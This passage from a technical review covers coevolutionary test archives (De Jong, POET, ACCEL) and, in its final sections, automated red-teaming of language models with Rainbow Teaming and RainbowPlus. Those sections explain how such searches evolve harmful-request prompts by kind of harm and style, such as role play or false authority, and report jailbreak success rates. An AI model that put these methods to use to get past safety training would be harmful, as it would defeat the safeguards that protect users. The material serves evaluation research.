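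T5 shows how a complete evaluation set differs from the failure archives of the previous section. An archive that scores challenges by how often the target fails would give T5 the highest possible score. But T5 is worthless for comparing A, B and C, and we can't tell from the table whether it is very hard or impossible. With a single finished model, a complete evaluation set is empty because there are no pairs to separate. The theorem therefore applies to suites that compare several learners, such as successive versions of a model, and not to catalogues of one model's failures.

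### An archive that keeps its gains

Coevolution keeps producing new learners and tests, so a set of tests that is complete for the current learners doesn't guarantee future progress. De Jong (2004), in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, designed an archive that guarantees progress in a specific sense. It stores learners and tests separately, and every outcome is a pass or a failure.

The program stores a new learner if no stored learner dominates it or has exactly the same outcomes. It stores a new test if the test is needed to show that a new learner qualifies, or if the test defeats a new learner that no stored test defeats. From time to time the program removes learners that others dominate, but it never removes tests.

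De Jong proved two things about this archive:

1. If one stored learner passes every test in some group of stored tests, then at any later time some stored learner also passes that whole group.
2. Whenever a new learner enters, it passes some group of tests that no single learner in the earlier archive passed in full.

The first holds because the archive removes a learner only when another does at least as well on every stored test, and it keeps all the old tests. The second holds for the group of all tests that the new learner passes. If an earlier learner had passed them all, it would either have had the same outcomes as the new one or have passed additional tests and dominated it. In both cases, the new learner would not have been added.

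The guarantee depends on keeping old tests. In an example from De Jong, a learner passes test A but not test B, and the program drops A because B is harder. A second learner then arrives that passes B but not A. With A gone, the second learner seems to dominate the first and replaces it, and the ability to pass A is lost without any record. De Jong showed that even if the program keeps reserve layers of dominated learners, with the tests that separate them, some sequence of arrivals still causes a loss for any fixed number of layers.

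The guarantee of progress applies to the archive as a whole, not to its newest model. A new model may fail tests that its predecessor passed, and the guarantee still holds because the archive keeps the predecessor. The guarantee is therefore less useful to a developer who can release only one model.

It also depends on something outside the archive to supply better learners and informative tests. If there are finitely many possible learners and tests, and the generator produces each with nonzero probability, the archive eventually reaches the best possible set of learners. This can take a very long time, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, point out that no one had bounds on how fast such archives improve.

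De Jong tried the archive on a game in which learners and tests are lists of three numbers. A learner passes a test if it matches or exceeds the test's largest number in the same position. The goal is to raise all three numbers, although most mutations lower them. Over 10,000 generations and 50 runs, the archive made steady progress, while the same generator without the archive soon got worse. The number of stored learners stayed small, but the number of stored tests kept growing, so an AI developer would have to run an ever longer suite on every new model.

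### How coevolution goes wrong

Without such an archive, coevolution often fails to produce general ability. One way it fails is overspecialisation, in which learners become good at whatever the current tests measure. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) imagines tennis players who evolve against slow opponents. They hit ever harder but neglect accuracy and stamina, so they lose to any all-round player.

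De Jong and Pollack saw this in a version of the numbers game with five numbers, in which 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another. Two of the four methods they compared neglected one or more of the numbers. The other two kept improving. They replaced a test only with its own offspring, and only if the offspring separated every pair of learners that its parent did and at least one more. This strict rule could also prevent progress. When de Jong later rounded the numbers so that small improvements didn't show, de Jong and Pollack's algorithm stopped improving.

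Tests that target weaknesses can help learners while also making them overspecialise. Pagie and Mitchell's fully evolving tests led to a rule of the best kind much more often than tests in which only the proportion of 1s evolved. But in the successful runs, the top rules from fully evolving tests classified 76% of random rows correctly on average, compared with 80% when only the proportion evolved, because they had become specialised to unusual rows.

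Another failure is cycling, in which learners beat their latest opponents, forget how to beat earlier ones, and later have to relearn how. Earlier experiments on the majority task had this problem. When most tests had a majority of 0s, rules that always answered 0 took over. Those rules failed tests with a majority of 1s, so such tests became common and rules that always answered 1 took over, and so on. Scores rise and fall throughout, so they don't show that nothing is improving.

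The usual remedy is to keep the best opponents from past generations in a "hall of fame" and test every new learner against some of them. Cartlidge points out that as the hall of fame grows, current opponents make up a shrinking share of the evaluation. Eventually the learners face something close to a fixed test suite, and the population can get stuck again, as Hillis's did.

Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that every contest has the same result. If every test defeats every learner, the learners all have the same score, so selection can't tell them apart and random mutations undo earlier gains. Ordinary scoring encourages this because a test that defeats every learner gets the top score and leaves the most offspring, while a more informative test that a few learners pass gradually disappears. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) note in *Substitution of the Fittest*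 that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side. Sorting favours the tests at the start, because almost any list defeats a random sorting network.

### Rewarding tests for losing sometimes

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed a remedy based on parasites. A parasite that spreads by contact between people, like the common cold, does better if its host stays on its feet. They therefore gave the highest reward to tests that defeat many learners but not all of them. Cartlidge's later version of the reward is

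f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²

Here x is the share of contests a test wins divided by the share the best current test wins, and v is the "virulence", between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest, at 1, when x = v.

| Relative score x | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1, tests keep their usual ranking. At v = 0.75, the most successful test scores no higher than one that wins half as often, and at v = 0.5 it scores zero.

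Cartlidge tried this on strings of 100 bits, where the string with more 1s wins. Mutations produced 0s and 1s equally often in the learners, but produced 1s 90% of the time in the tests. With ordinary scoring, the two populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged. With v = 0.75 from the start, they stayed engaged for the whole run. Lowering v after they had disengaged had no effect, because the tests then all had the same score and no formula could rank them.

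Softer tests also limit how much learners improve. When Cartlidge made a single population compete against itself, so that it could hardly disengage, the strings reached an average of 99.1% 1s at v = 1, 94.8% at v = 0.75 and 75.1% at v = 0.5. Tests work best when they are as hard as possible without causing disengagement, and that level of difficulty changes during a run.

On a more practical problem, sorting networks for 13 inputs, Cartlidge and Bullock found a clear benefit with populations of 25, but it shrank with populations of 50 and 100. They considered this suggestive but not conclusive, because they couldn't tell directly whether less disengagement was the cause.

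Later methods adjust themselves. In *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011), Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud lower v when the tests' average score rises above a target and raise it when the score falls below. They report that this was more efficient than a fixed v on sorting networks and maze navigation. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge instead replace some of the best members of the leading population with some of its worst, and do the reverse in the trailing population. This kept the populations engaged more reliably, though they tried it only in a game much like the bit-string game.

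Another option is to reward tests directly for separating learners. Yo and de Jong compared ways to score tests on a small majority task with only 512 possible tests, so they could check each learner on all of them. The best score weighted difficulty at 70% and separation at 30%, with extra credit for separating pairs of learners that few other tests separate. Their very strong significance levels are less convincing than they look, because they treated successive generations as independent and ran each method only ten times.

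These remedies matter when a developer trains on the archive, because if every copy of the model fails a challenge, that challenge doesn't help the developer choose between them. POET's minimal criterion addresses the same problem by excluding challenges that are too easy or too hard for the current solvers.

### What one wrong outcome does

All these proofs assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Hillis's program could check whether a list was in order, and the numbers game needs only a comparison. Graders of language models are less reliable, and the worked table shows how much one grading error can distort the results.

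Suppose the archive holds learners A and C and tests T2, T3 and T4. Learner B arrives. A dominates it, so B should stay out. In the same batch comes T1, the earlier question about the Loire and the Rhine. All three learners answer correctly, but A writes "the Rhein" and the grader records a failure:

| | T1 as recorded | T2 | T3 | T4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
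| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

T1 now separates B from A, which no sound test in the table does. A no longer dominates B, so B enters the archive along with T1, the test that shows B's supposed value. De Jong's archive never removes tests, so T1 stays permanently. Under the second part of the guarantee, this even qualifies as progress, because B is the first learner recorded as passing both T1 and T3, although A actually passes both.

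Trimming the archive to a complete evaluation set wouldn't help, because T1 is the only test that separates B from A, so every complete set must include it. Before the error, T1 was one of the two tests that could be removed.

A false pass does a different kind of harm. If the grader wrongly passes A on T4, A dominates C, and the program removes C, the only learner that can really pass T4. The records don't show this loss because they list A as passing T4.

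Chance can have the same effect without any grader error. Suppose two identical models each pass a certain kind of test half the time. With one try per test, each model will appear to beat the other on about a quarter of the tests. The probability that a given model never appears to win in 20 tests is about 0.3%, so the archive will almost certainly contain false evidence in both directions. Repeated tries reduce this problem, but they don't help with a grader that rejects "Rhein" every time.

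The search also tends to find such errors, because it rewards tests that separate pairs no earlier test has separated. Suppose a developer has ten successive versions of a model, each at least as good as the last at everything. The versions form 45 pairs, and the older version in a pair never beats the newer one on a sound test. Any test on which it does is an error or a fluke. Real models sometimes get worse at something, so the developer can't discard all such tests and has to check them. This is feasible because a complete set for ten models has at most 90 tests. People can read that many, starting with those that are the only evidence that an older model beats a newer one at something.

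## Experiments in simulation: POET and its controls

De Jong's archive preserves progress but doesn't produce better learners or harder tests. POET produces both by evolving obstacle courses and training simulated walkers to cross them. Because everything runs in a simulator, researchers can switch off one part of POET, rerun it and see what changes.

POET builds on a simpler method. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with the neural networks that steer through them. Under their minimal criterion, a network may have offspring if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may have offspring if at least one current network solves it. Without scores or rankings, this rule produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes in a single run. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe two weaknesses.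 Once a network has solved a maze, the method does not select for better performance on it. The method also deletes any maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could learn it with a little training, so mazes get harder only by drift.

### How POET works

The solvers in POET are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network reads ten distance sensors and 14 measures of posture and movement, and drives the motors in the hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors. Falling subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. To solve a course, the walker must reach the far end with at least 230 points.

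A course is a short list of numbers: the roughness of the ground, the range of gap widths, the range of stump heights, and the height and number of any stairs. The program draws the actual obstacles from these ranges and stores the random seed, so the course is identical on every attempt. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained walker. It then repeats the following steps, some of them only at intervals:

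1. Find the courses whose walkers score at least 200, and make up to 512 altered copies of them. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
2. Test that walker on the new course. Discard the course if the score is below 50 or above 300.
3. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, using the novelty-search formula on the courses' numbers, with the five most similar courses, past or present, as neighbours.
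4. Go down the ranking and test all the current walkers on each new course. Give the course the best one, check again that the score lies between 50 and 300, and admit the course. Stop when the quota for the round is full.
5. If more than 20 courses are now active, retire the oldest.
6. Train each walker on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored well.
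7. Test every walker on every other active course, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best newcomer beats a course's present walker, a copy of the newcomer takes over.

Step 7 is solver transfer. The novelty ranking in step 3 comes from the paper's supplement. In the main text, Wang and colleagues instead describe admitting the lowest-scoring courses first, though they use novelty again in their later work.

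The band from 50 to 300 is POET's minimal criterion, and it guards against the disengagement that can stall other coevolving populations. It is looser than Brant and Stanley's rule. POET admits a course on which a walker scores 60, which is far from solving it, because further training may close the difference. POET can therefore admit a course that no walker could finish, such as an easy stretch followed by an impossibly wide gap. Such a course is unlikely to spread, because its walker would need 200 points before the course could reproduce, and POET eventually retires it by age.

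POET's collection of courses also differs from a MAP-Elites archive because it has no cells and never replaces a course with a better one of the same kind. Retired courses still count in the novelty calculation, but walkers no longer train on them. POET does not guarantee that its walkers keep old abilities, whereas De Jong's archive guarantees this for its collection of learners.

### Three controls

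Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers could learn the hard courses from scratch, which would make most of POET's method unnecessary. They trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had created and solved, with five attempts per course of up to 16,000 training steps each.

| Course | Best score from scratch (230 needed) |
| --- | --- |
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
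| Steep stairs | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

The walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

POET solved every course in this comparison because the researchers chose the courses from among its successes. They point out that an open-ended search has no target fixed in advance, so some selection afterwards is hard to avoid. The control shows that these courses are very hard to learn directly, but it gives no estimate of how often POET would solve a course designed by someone else.

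A fairer control is a curriculum, a series of courses that leads up to the target. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues graded courses by three conditions: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. They called a course "challenging" if it met one condition, "very challenging" if it met two, and "extremely challenging" if it met all three. The corresponding values in the standard hard version of the walking task are 2, 3 and 1.

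The curriculum started on flat ground and randomly made the obstacles harder, a step at a time, until they matched the target. The walker moved to the next course whenever it scored 200. It often solved the challenging targets but consistently failed the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors. That total leaves out most of POET's work on the other active courses, some of which may have proved useful only by chance. But POET was solving many of those courses at the same time. The control also tests only one kind of curriculum, in which obstacles never get easier and the walker never returns to an earlier course.

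The control most relevant to stepping stones is POET with solver transfer switched off. None of the three runs without transfer solved an extremely challenging course, while all three ordinary runs did. The ordinary runs also covered more of the space of possible courses. Wang and colleagues measured this by drawing 3,000 random courses of the three grades and finding the distance from each to the nearest course that POET had solved. The difference has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but that is based on the 3,000 sampled courses, and there were only three runs of each kind.

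Switching off transfer also saves a lot of computation. With 20 active courses, one round of transfer requires 380 trial training steps, the same number as 19 ordinary rounds of training. Wang and colleagues don't mention giving the control extra training to compensate. Some of the gap could come from POET's additional computation, although the control produced no extremely challenging courses at all, which is a large effect to explain that way.

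### Useful transfers and lucky ones

Each of the three ordinary runs included about 19,000 rounds in which POET tested agents from all the other courses on one course. In 49% to 54% of these rounds, one of those agents replaced the course's current agent.

Wang and colleagues traced one case in which transfer between courses led to a better walker. The walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET made a copy of the course with small stumps and started the crouching walker on it. The walker kept stumbling at first, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching walker and scored 349 after further training. When the researchers trained the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without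 transfer, it reached 309 and never learned to stand.

In this example, a skill learned on a harder challenge also helped on an easier one. But both walkers scored far above the pass mark of 230, so a pass/fail grader would have given them the same result, and POET would not have made the replacement.

The high replacement rate is weaker evidence. Up to 38 candidates compete for each course (19 walkers with two tries each), and the best of them has to beat only a single score, so a lucky training step is sometimes enough. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Enhanced POET* that the high rate pointed to many false positives. They introduced a stricter rule that requires a newcomer to beat the best of the present walker's last five scores, first without further training and then again after a training step. The replacement rate fell from 50% to 22%. POET still produced courses as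 hard and as varied as before, with about 80% of the computation, so many of the earlier replacements had probably contributed little. Removing the trial training step altogether worked badly because some useful newcomers need a little training before their advantage shows.

### Enhanced POET

The original POET could vary only the few obstacles its designers had listed, and it measured novelty by the same list. Enhanced POET replaces both the list and the novelty measure.

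The new novelty measure ignores what a course looks like and uses only how the walkers rank on it. The program tests every active and archived walker on the course, limits very low and very high scores to fixed bounds, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists of ranks. Suppose five walkers get these scores, with the ranks in brackets:

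| Walker | Gentle hills | Steep hills | Stumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 290 (0.5) | 200 (0.5) | 200 (0.25) |
| B | 270 (0.25) | 180 (0.25) | 170 (0) |
| C | 250 (0) | 150 (0) | 130 (−0.25) |
| D | 220 (−0.25) | 120 (−0.25) | 90 (−0.5) |
| E | 150 (−0.5) | 70 (−0.5) | 240 (0.5) |

The steep hills are harder for every walker but don't change their ranking, so their distance from the gentle hills is zero. Walker E keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on hills but helps it step over stumps. The course with stumps therefore ranks the walkers differently, and its distance from the gentle hills is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12.

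Wang and colleagues based the measure on de Jong and Pollack's idea that a useful test reveals new distinctions between learners. It requires no knowledge of walking or terrain, so nobody has to choose a descriptor by hand. On the original courses, it took 82% more computation to match the hand-made measure, a modest increase for a measure that could work with other kinds of challenge. Like a complete evaluation set, though, it requires several solvers to compare, and a grading error can look like a new distinction.

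Enhanced POET describes terrain with another small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks are so simple that they produce flat or sloping ground. As mutations add nodes and connections, the landscapes become more intricate. In principle, such networks can describe any landscape at any level of detail.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether such a search keeps producing new challenges. They count a course if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far, including archived ones, and if some walker later solved it. In the median of five runs of each version, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET but was still rising at 60,000 in Enhanced POET, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau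 to its limited terrain. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because Enhanced POET also changed the novelty measure and the transfer rule.

Enhanced POET repeated the earlier controls more carefully. From each of five runs, it took the early, middle and late courses with the lowest initial scores. It then trained new walkers on them with POET's own learning algorithm and with PPO, a widely used alternative. Each algorithm was tried both directly and through a curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height. This time the computing budget explicitly included transfer attempts into the target course and its ancestors. The controls could solve early courses, but direct training solved none of the late ones, and the curriculum also did significantly worse there than POET. Because the controls included PPO, the result doesn't depend only on a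 weakness in POET's own training method.

The walkers remained specialists. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers on the first 80 courses of one run, none could solve most of them. Walkers from late courses often failed on earlier, easier ones. The rising count shows that the collection of courses and walkers keeps growing, but it is weak evidence that any one walker becomes more capable overall. An Enhanced POET run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or 9,000 core-days, compared with about 2,560 for the original POET.

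### Transfer in a game with keys and monsters

In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) studied solver transfer in PINSKY, a version of POET for simple video games. The player has to collect a key and carry it to a door while being chased by monsters. In four of the eight runs, levels could have several doors, and the player had to visit them all.

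A game level can be impossible to win, for instance if a wall encloses the key. PINSKY therefore tests each new level with two players that are not part of the population. It rejects the level as too easy if a player making random moves wins, and as too hard if a planning program, which simulates possible moves before choosing one, loses. The planner has only 40 milliseconds per move, so PINSKY may reject some levels that are difficult but solvable. But any level the planner wins is solvable, even if none of the learning players can solve it yet.

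After the runs, Dharna and colleagues sorted the levels into "species" by six features, such as the number of monsters and the length of the path to the key. Most transfers took place within a species (66% in one run with several doors). But they report that 39% to 75% of the solved levels across the six runs that used the solvability check involved a transfer from another species, and they call such transfers crucial.

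The evidence for "crucial" is weaker than these percentages suggest. No run blocked only the transfers between species, so some of the levels might have been solved without them. The percentages also depend on how similar two levels must be to count as one species, since a stricter threshold roughly doubled the number of species. The paper also describes the percentages inconsistently, once as the share of solved levels that had such a transfer and once as the chance of solving a level that had one.

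In one traced example, PINSKY copied an unsolved level and moved a monster into the player's path. The player that trained on this harder copy later transferred back to the original level and solved it, although no player ever solved the copy while it was active. A challenge can therefore be a useful stepping stone even if no player solves it.

Dharna and colleagues also found that a high rate of transfer can be a symptom of a bad score. The game's built-in score gives one point each for killing a monster, picking up the key and opening the door. Players learned to kill monsters instead of winning. A player that killed two monsters could replace one that had killed one, even if this moved it further from learning to reach the door. The researchers then switched to a score that rewards reaching the door quickly. Transfers became less frequent, and the share of solved levels rose:

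| Levels | Built-in score | Score for reaching the door | Same score, no solvability check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One door | 62% | 90% and 83% | 61% |
| Several doors | 13% and 8% | 29% | 10% |

Each percentage comes from a single run. The last column is hard to compare with the others because some levels may have been impossible without the check. The levels also became much more alike without it, as Dharna and colleagues had predicted, but one run of each type is weak evidence for their prediction.

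Grader error therefore exists in simulation too. The program counted the monsters correctly, but the count was a poor measure of the task.

### Training one generalist by regret

POET needs a population of solvers because each learns a different course. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, trained a single solver on evolved levels instead. Their algorithm, ACCEL, chooses levels by regret, which the MADRID football search also used:

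regret = V(best possible policy) − V(learner)

Here V is the average score. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, regret ranks levels quite differently from the failure rate:

| Level | Best possible | Learner | Failure rate | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Within reach | 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.7 |
| Mostly luck | 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.1 |

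The last two levels have the same failure rate, but the learner has much more to gain from practice on one of them.

The best possible result is usually unknown. MADRID estimated it with reference players, while ACCEL uses the learner's own expectations. As the learner plays, it predicts how many points it will still collect. Let δₜ be the amount by which things went better than predicted at step t, with γ and λ as two constants that give later surprises less weight:

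Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

estimated regret = average over all steps of max(Aₜ, 0)

The estimate counts only results that are better than the learner expected. A learner that has never solved a level comes to expect failure and gets no such results, so the estimate falls towards zero whether the level is impossible or just unsolved so far. The estimate thus favours levels where the learner sometimes succeeds, which is roughly what POET's hand-set band does. It would also stay high on a level decided by a coin toss, where the learner would keep beating its expectations by luck although there is nothing to learn.

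ACCEL keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret. It trains the learner on a stored level, makes small random changes to that level, and stores the result if its estimated regret is high enough. In theory, the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret if this process reaches an equilibrium, but Parker-Holder and colleagues note that such systems don't always reach one in practice.

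Their maze experiments show how much the rule for choosing levels matters. Each method trained five learners, which then faced twelve kinds of unfamiliar maze:

| How training levels were chosen | Mazes solved |
| --- | --- |
| A trained adversary, rewarded when the learner does badly | 5% |
| A trained adversary, rewarded for regret relative to a second learner | 39% |
| At random | 62% |
| At random, then kept if estimated regret was high | 71% |
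| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% |

Choosing levels only because the learner failed them was far worse than choosing at random. The adversary in the first two rows is hard to train, which explains part of their poor results. But a similar adversary rewarded for regret produced a much better learner, so the objective matters a great deal. Without the band of 50 to 300, POET's objective would be close to the one in the first row.

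Altering earlier levels also helped. In a shorter experiment with eleven of the mazes, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edits with the same number of fresh random levels, and the share of mazes solved fell from 79% to 58%. An editor trained to maximise estimated regret reached 74%, no better than random edits.

ACCEL does not transfer solvers between courses, but on POET's walking courses its store still filled with more and more extremely challenging ones. POET without transfer had solved no extremely challenging courses. The two results are not directly comparable, because a course can enter ACCEL's store before the learner has solved it. Ten walkers trained with ACCEL solved an average of 12% of new extremely challenging courses, compared with 1% and 2% for walkers trained using two other ways of choosing courses.

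Parker-Holder and colleagues also reconstructed the obstacle settings of six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved. ACCEL's walkers had an average success rate between 0% and 12% on each setting. But POET's walkers had trained on one fixed course per setting, while ACCEL's met newly drawn obstacles every time. Nobody tested POET's walkers under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show which method produces the better walker. It does suggest that solving one fixed course may be much easier than solving the full range of courses with the same settings.

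ACCEL needs far less computation than POET, using one graphics processor and about two billion simulated steps. Parker-Holder and colleagues put this at less than 0.05% of POET's total in one passage and less than 0.5% in another, so the saving is at least two-hundredfold. ACCEL is also closer than POET's population of specialists to the practical situation of a developer who wants one capable model. Solver transfer is essential to POET, but ACCEL's results make it doubtful that every system of this kind needs it.

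### From obstacle courses to language models

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) extends the minimal criterion to language models. Its system, AC/DC, evolves models and tasks together. It filters out models that produce gibberish, since gibberish might match a correct answer by accident, and tasks that no model in the population can solve.

The second filter helps remove invalid challenges, since every model will often fail a task with a wrong answer key. It also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the present models, which a test suite will need when the models improve. POET's band would keep some of these tasks, but it relies on a score for partial progress. Many language tasks have no such score. For example, marking an answer to a mathematics problem wrong doesn't show whether it was nearly right or hopeless. PINSKY's use of an independent solver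 is a better fit where such a solver exists. In programming, a working fix written by a person can show that a task is solvable before any model solves it.

When a walker reaches the end of a course in POET, the simulator confirms it, which proves that the course can be solved. For a language model, the proof is only as reliable as the grader, because a false pass would make an impossible task look solvable. In tests of harmful requests, solvability is rarely in doubt, since the model can always refuse, but the grader may be wrong that a response was harmful. POET's experiments don't involve that judgement, so they can't show how a search behaves when its grader makes such mistakes.

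POET also trains walkers on its courses, so a walker's score on its own course comes from a test it has practised thousands of times. ACCEL's 12% on newly drawn courses is closer to what a test suite should measure. A developer who trains a model on the failures in an archive can no longer use those challenges to find out whether the model has improved in general. The developer needs new challenges that are kept out of training, ideally including some from a search that started independently of the first.

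## Archive search for failures of language models

A search for harmful responses from a language model usually uses another language model as the grader. Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, was the first quality-diversity search of this kind, and most later work modifies it.

### How Rainbow Teaming fills its archive

The main archive is a ten-by-ten grid. One axis lists kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists styles of asking, such as slang, role play or a false claim of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The generator, a version of Llama 2 70B, writes the first prompts from scratch. As in the earlier trivia example, the search then alters stored prompts to fit other cells. Four details are specific to this search:

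1. It strongly prefers destination cells whose present prompts score poorly.
2. The generator rewrites each prompt twice, first for the new kind of harm and then for the new style.
3. A filter discards the result if it shares too many short sequences of words with its parent.
4. If the cell is occupied, a judging model, also a version of Llama 2 70B, reads the target's responses to the new prompt and the old one, and the search keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response.

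Choosing the target cell before writing a prompt helps the search cover kinds of prompt that the generator rarely produces, and it saves effort on cells that already hold a strong prompt. The search also needs no classifier to sort the prompts, but nothing in the loop checks whether a new prompt matches its cell's label.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared responses instead of scoring them for two reasons. Earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. Grading errors matter more in a search, because the search keeps prompts whose responses the grader overrates. A score also has a maximum, and no later prompt can replace one that has reached it.

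They tested this with a version guided by Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. That version soon reached the maximum score and then made few replacements, and GPT-4 rated its archive lower than the one built by comparison. But the two versions used different models as graders, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from comparison itself. Comparison also picks a winner even when both responses are harmless, so someone still has to measure how many prompts in the finished archive elicit unsafe responses.

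### Results against the models of 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B drew responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least 90% for the larger versions of Llama 2. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't describe current ones.

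These success rates also differ from a failure rate on a fixed suite. Each iteration handled a batch of 16 or 32 prompts (the paper gives both sizes), so a run produced 32,000 to 64,000 candidates, or several hundred per cell. A success rate of 92% means that the prompt kept after all those attempts worked in 92 of the 100 cells. An ordinary hostile request would succeed far less often.

The targets in these runs had no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). When Samvelyan and colleagues added an old Llama 2 system prompt that stressed safety, the rate fell to 51%. Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

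The similarity filter, which discarded about 24% of the new prompts, also lowers the success rate. Without it, the search reached a 99% success rate, but by reusing a few very effective prompts in many cells. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts in a collection overlap in wording (0 for no overlap, 1 for identical texts), rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Judged by success rate alone, the version without the filter would look better. The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two offspring of the same parent can still be nearly identical.

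Samvelyan and colleagues also tested each finished archive on the other models and on GPT-4o. They counted a prompt as successful if Llama Guard flagged any of four responses. On average, the archives kept about half of their original success rate, but the result depended heavily on which model the prompts were evolved against and which they were tested on. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked on the other four models 48% to 67% of the time, while prompts evolved against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. An archive built on a weak model is therefore a poor test of a strong one, which is a problem for any test suite that must remain useful after its original model is replaced.

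### Evidence on stepping stones

Two controls tested whether the archive itself helps. In one, the generator wrote every new prompt without using the stored ones. In the other, it altered stored prompts but only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2-chat 7B than the full method. The first result suggests that building on earlier finds helps, as it did in the football search, and the second suggests that moving prompts between cells helps further. Both results come from three runs against one small model.

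In the trivia experiment, the archive sorts questions by topic, question word and length, and the target is again Llama 2-chat 7B. A question gets a fitness of 1 if the judging model rates it as factual and rates the answer from the larger Llama 2-chat 70B above the target's. A question that fails this test can still fill an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1, so that later questions can build on it.

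| | Mean fitness | Coverage | Self-BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With stepping stones | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Every question written from scratch | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Because a stored question scores either 1 or 0.1, these means imply that about 90% of the stored questions succeeded with stepping stones and about 77% when the generator worked from scratch. Working from scratch also left many cells for short questions empty. This is decent evidence that stepping stones help, though most stored questions succeeded without them.

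The larger model serves the same purpose here as the reference policies in the football search, and it has the same limitation. The search does not record a failure when both models give the same wrong answer.

### Many prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell hold any number of prompts. Comparing each new prompt with everything already in the cell would take too long, so the method goes back to scoring each one separately. A small version of Llama Guard estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and the search stores every prompt whose response scores above 0.6.

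RainbowPlus's archive for one target, Ministral 8B, ended up with 10,418 prompts on average, while Rainbow Teaming keeps 100 by design. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of the search, because RainbowPlus generated about 20,000 prompts, 20 in each of 1,000 iterations, and kept about half of them. It is also unclear how varied the 10,418 prompts are. Dang and colleagues measured variety only on a reduced archive with the best prompt from each cell, because measuring it on the full collection required too much computation. The reduced archive was usually about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's.

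The best prompt from each cell succeeded 66% to 97% of the time across four target models from 2024. A rerun of Rainbow Teaming succeeded only 36% to 47% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 3% to 14% on Gemma 2 9B. The original Rainbow Teaming paper reported success rates above 90% on every target. The rerun used a generator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and half as many iterations, which probably explains part of the gap.

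Dang and colleagues also started from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a fixed benchmark, and counted a request as a success if any altered version of it worked. They report an average success rate of 81.1% over twelve targets, against 77.2% for the best rival method. The average was 93.8% on the ten open models, most of which were from 2023 and already old in 2025, but 17.5% on the two commercial models. The rate on GPT-4o Mini was 29%. The least impressive result was on the newest target, GPT-4.1 Nano, where the method reached 6% and the rival reached 20.5%.

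### Attackers trained for each kind of prompt

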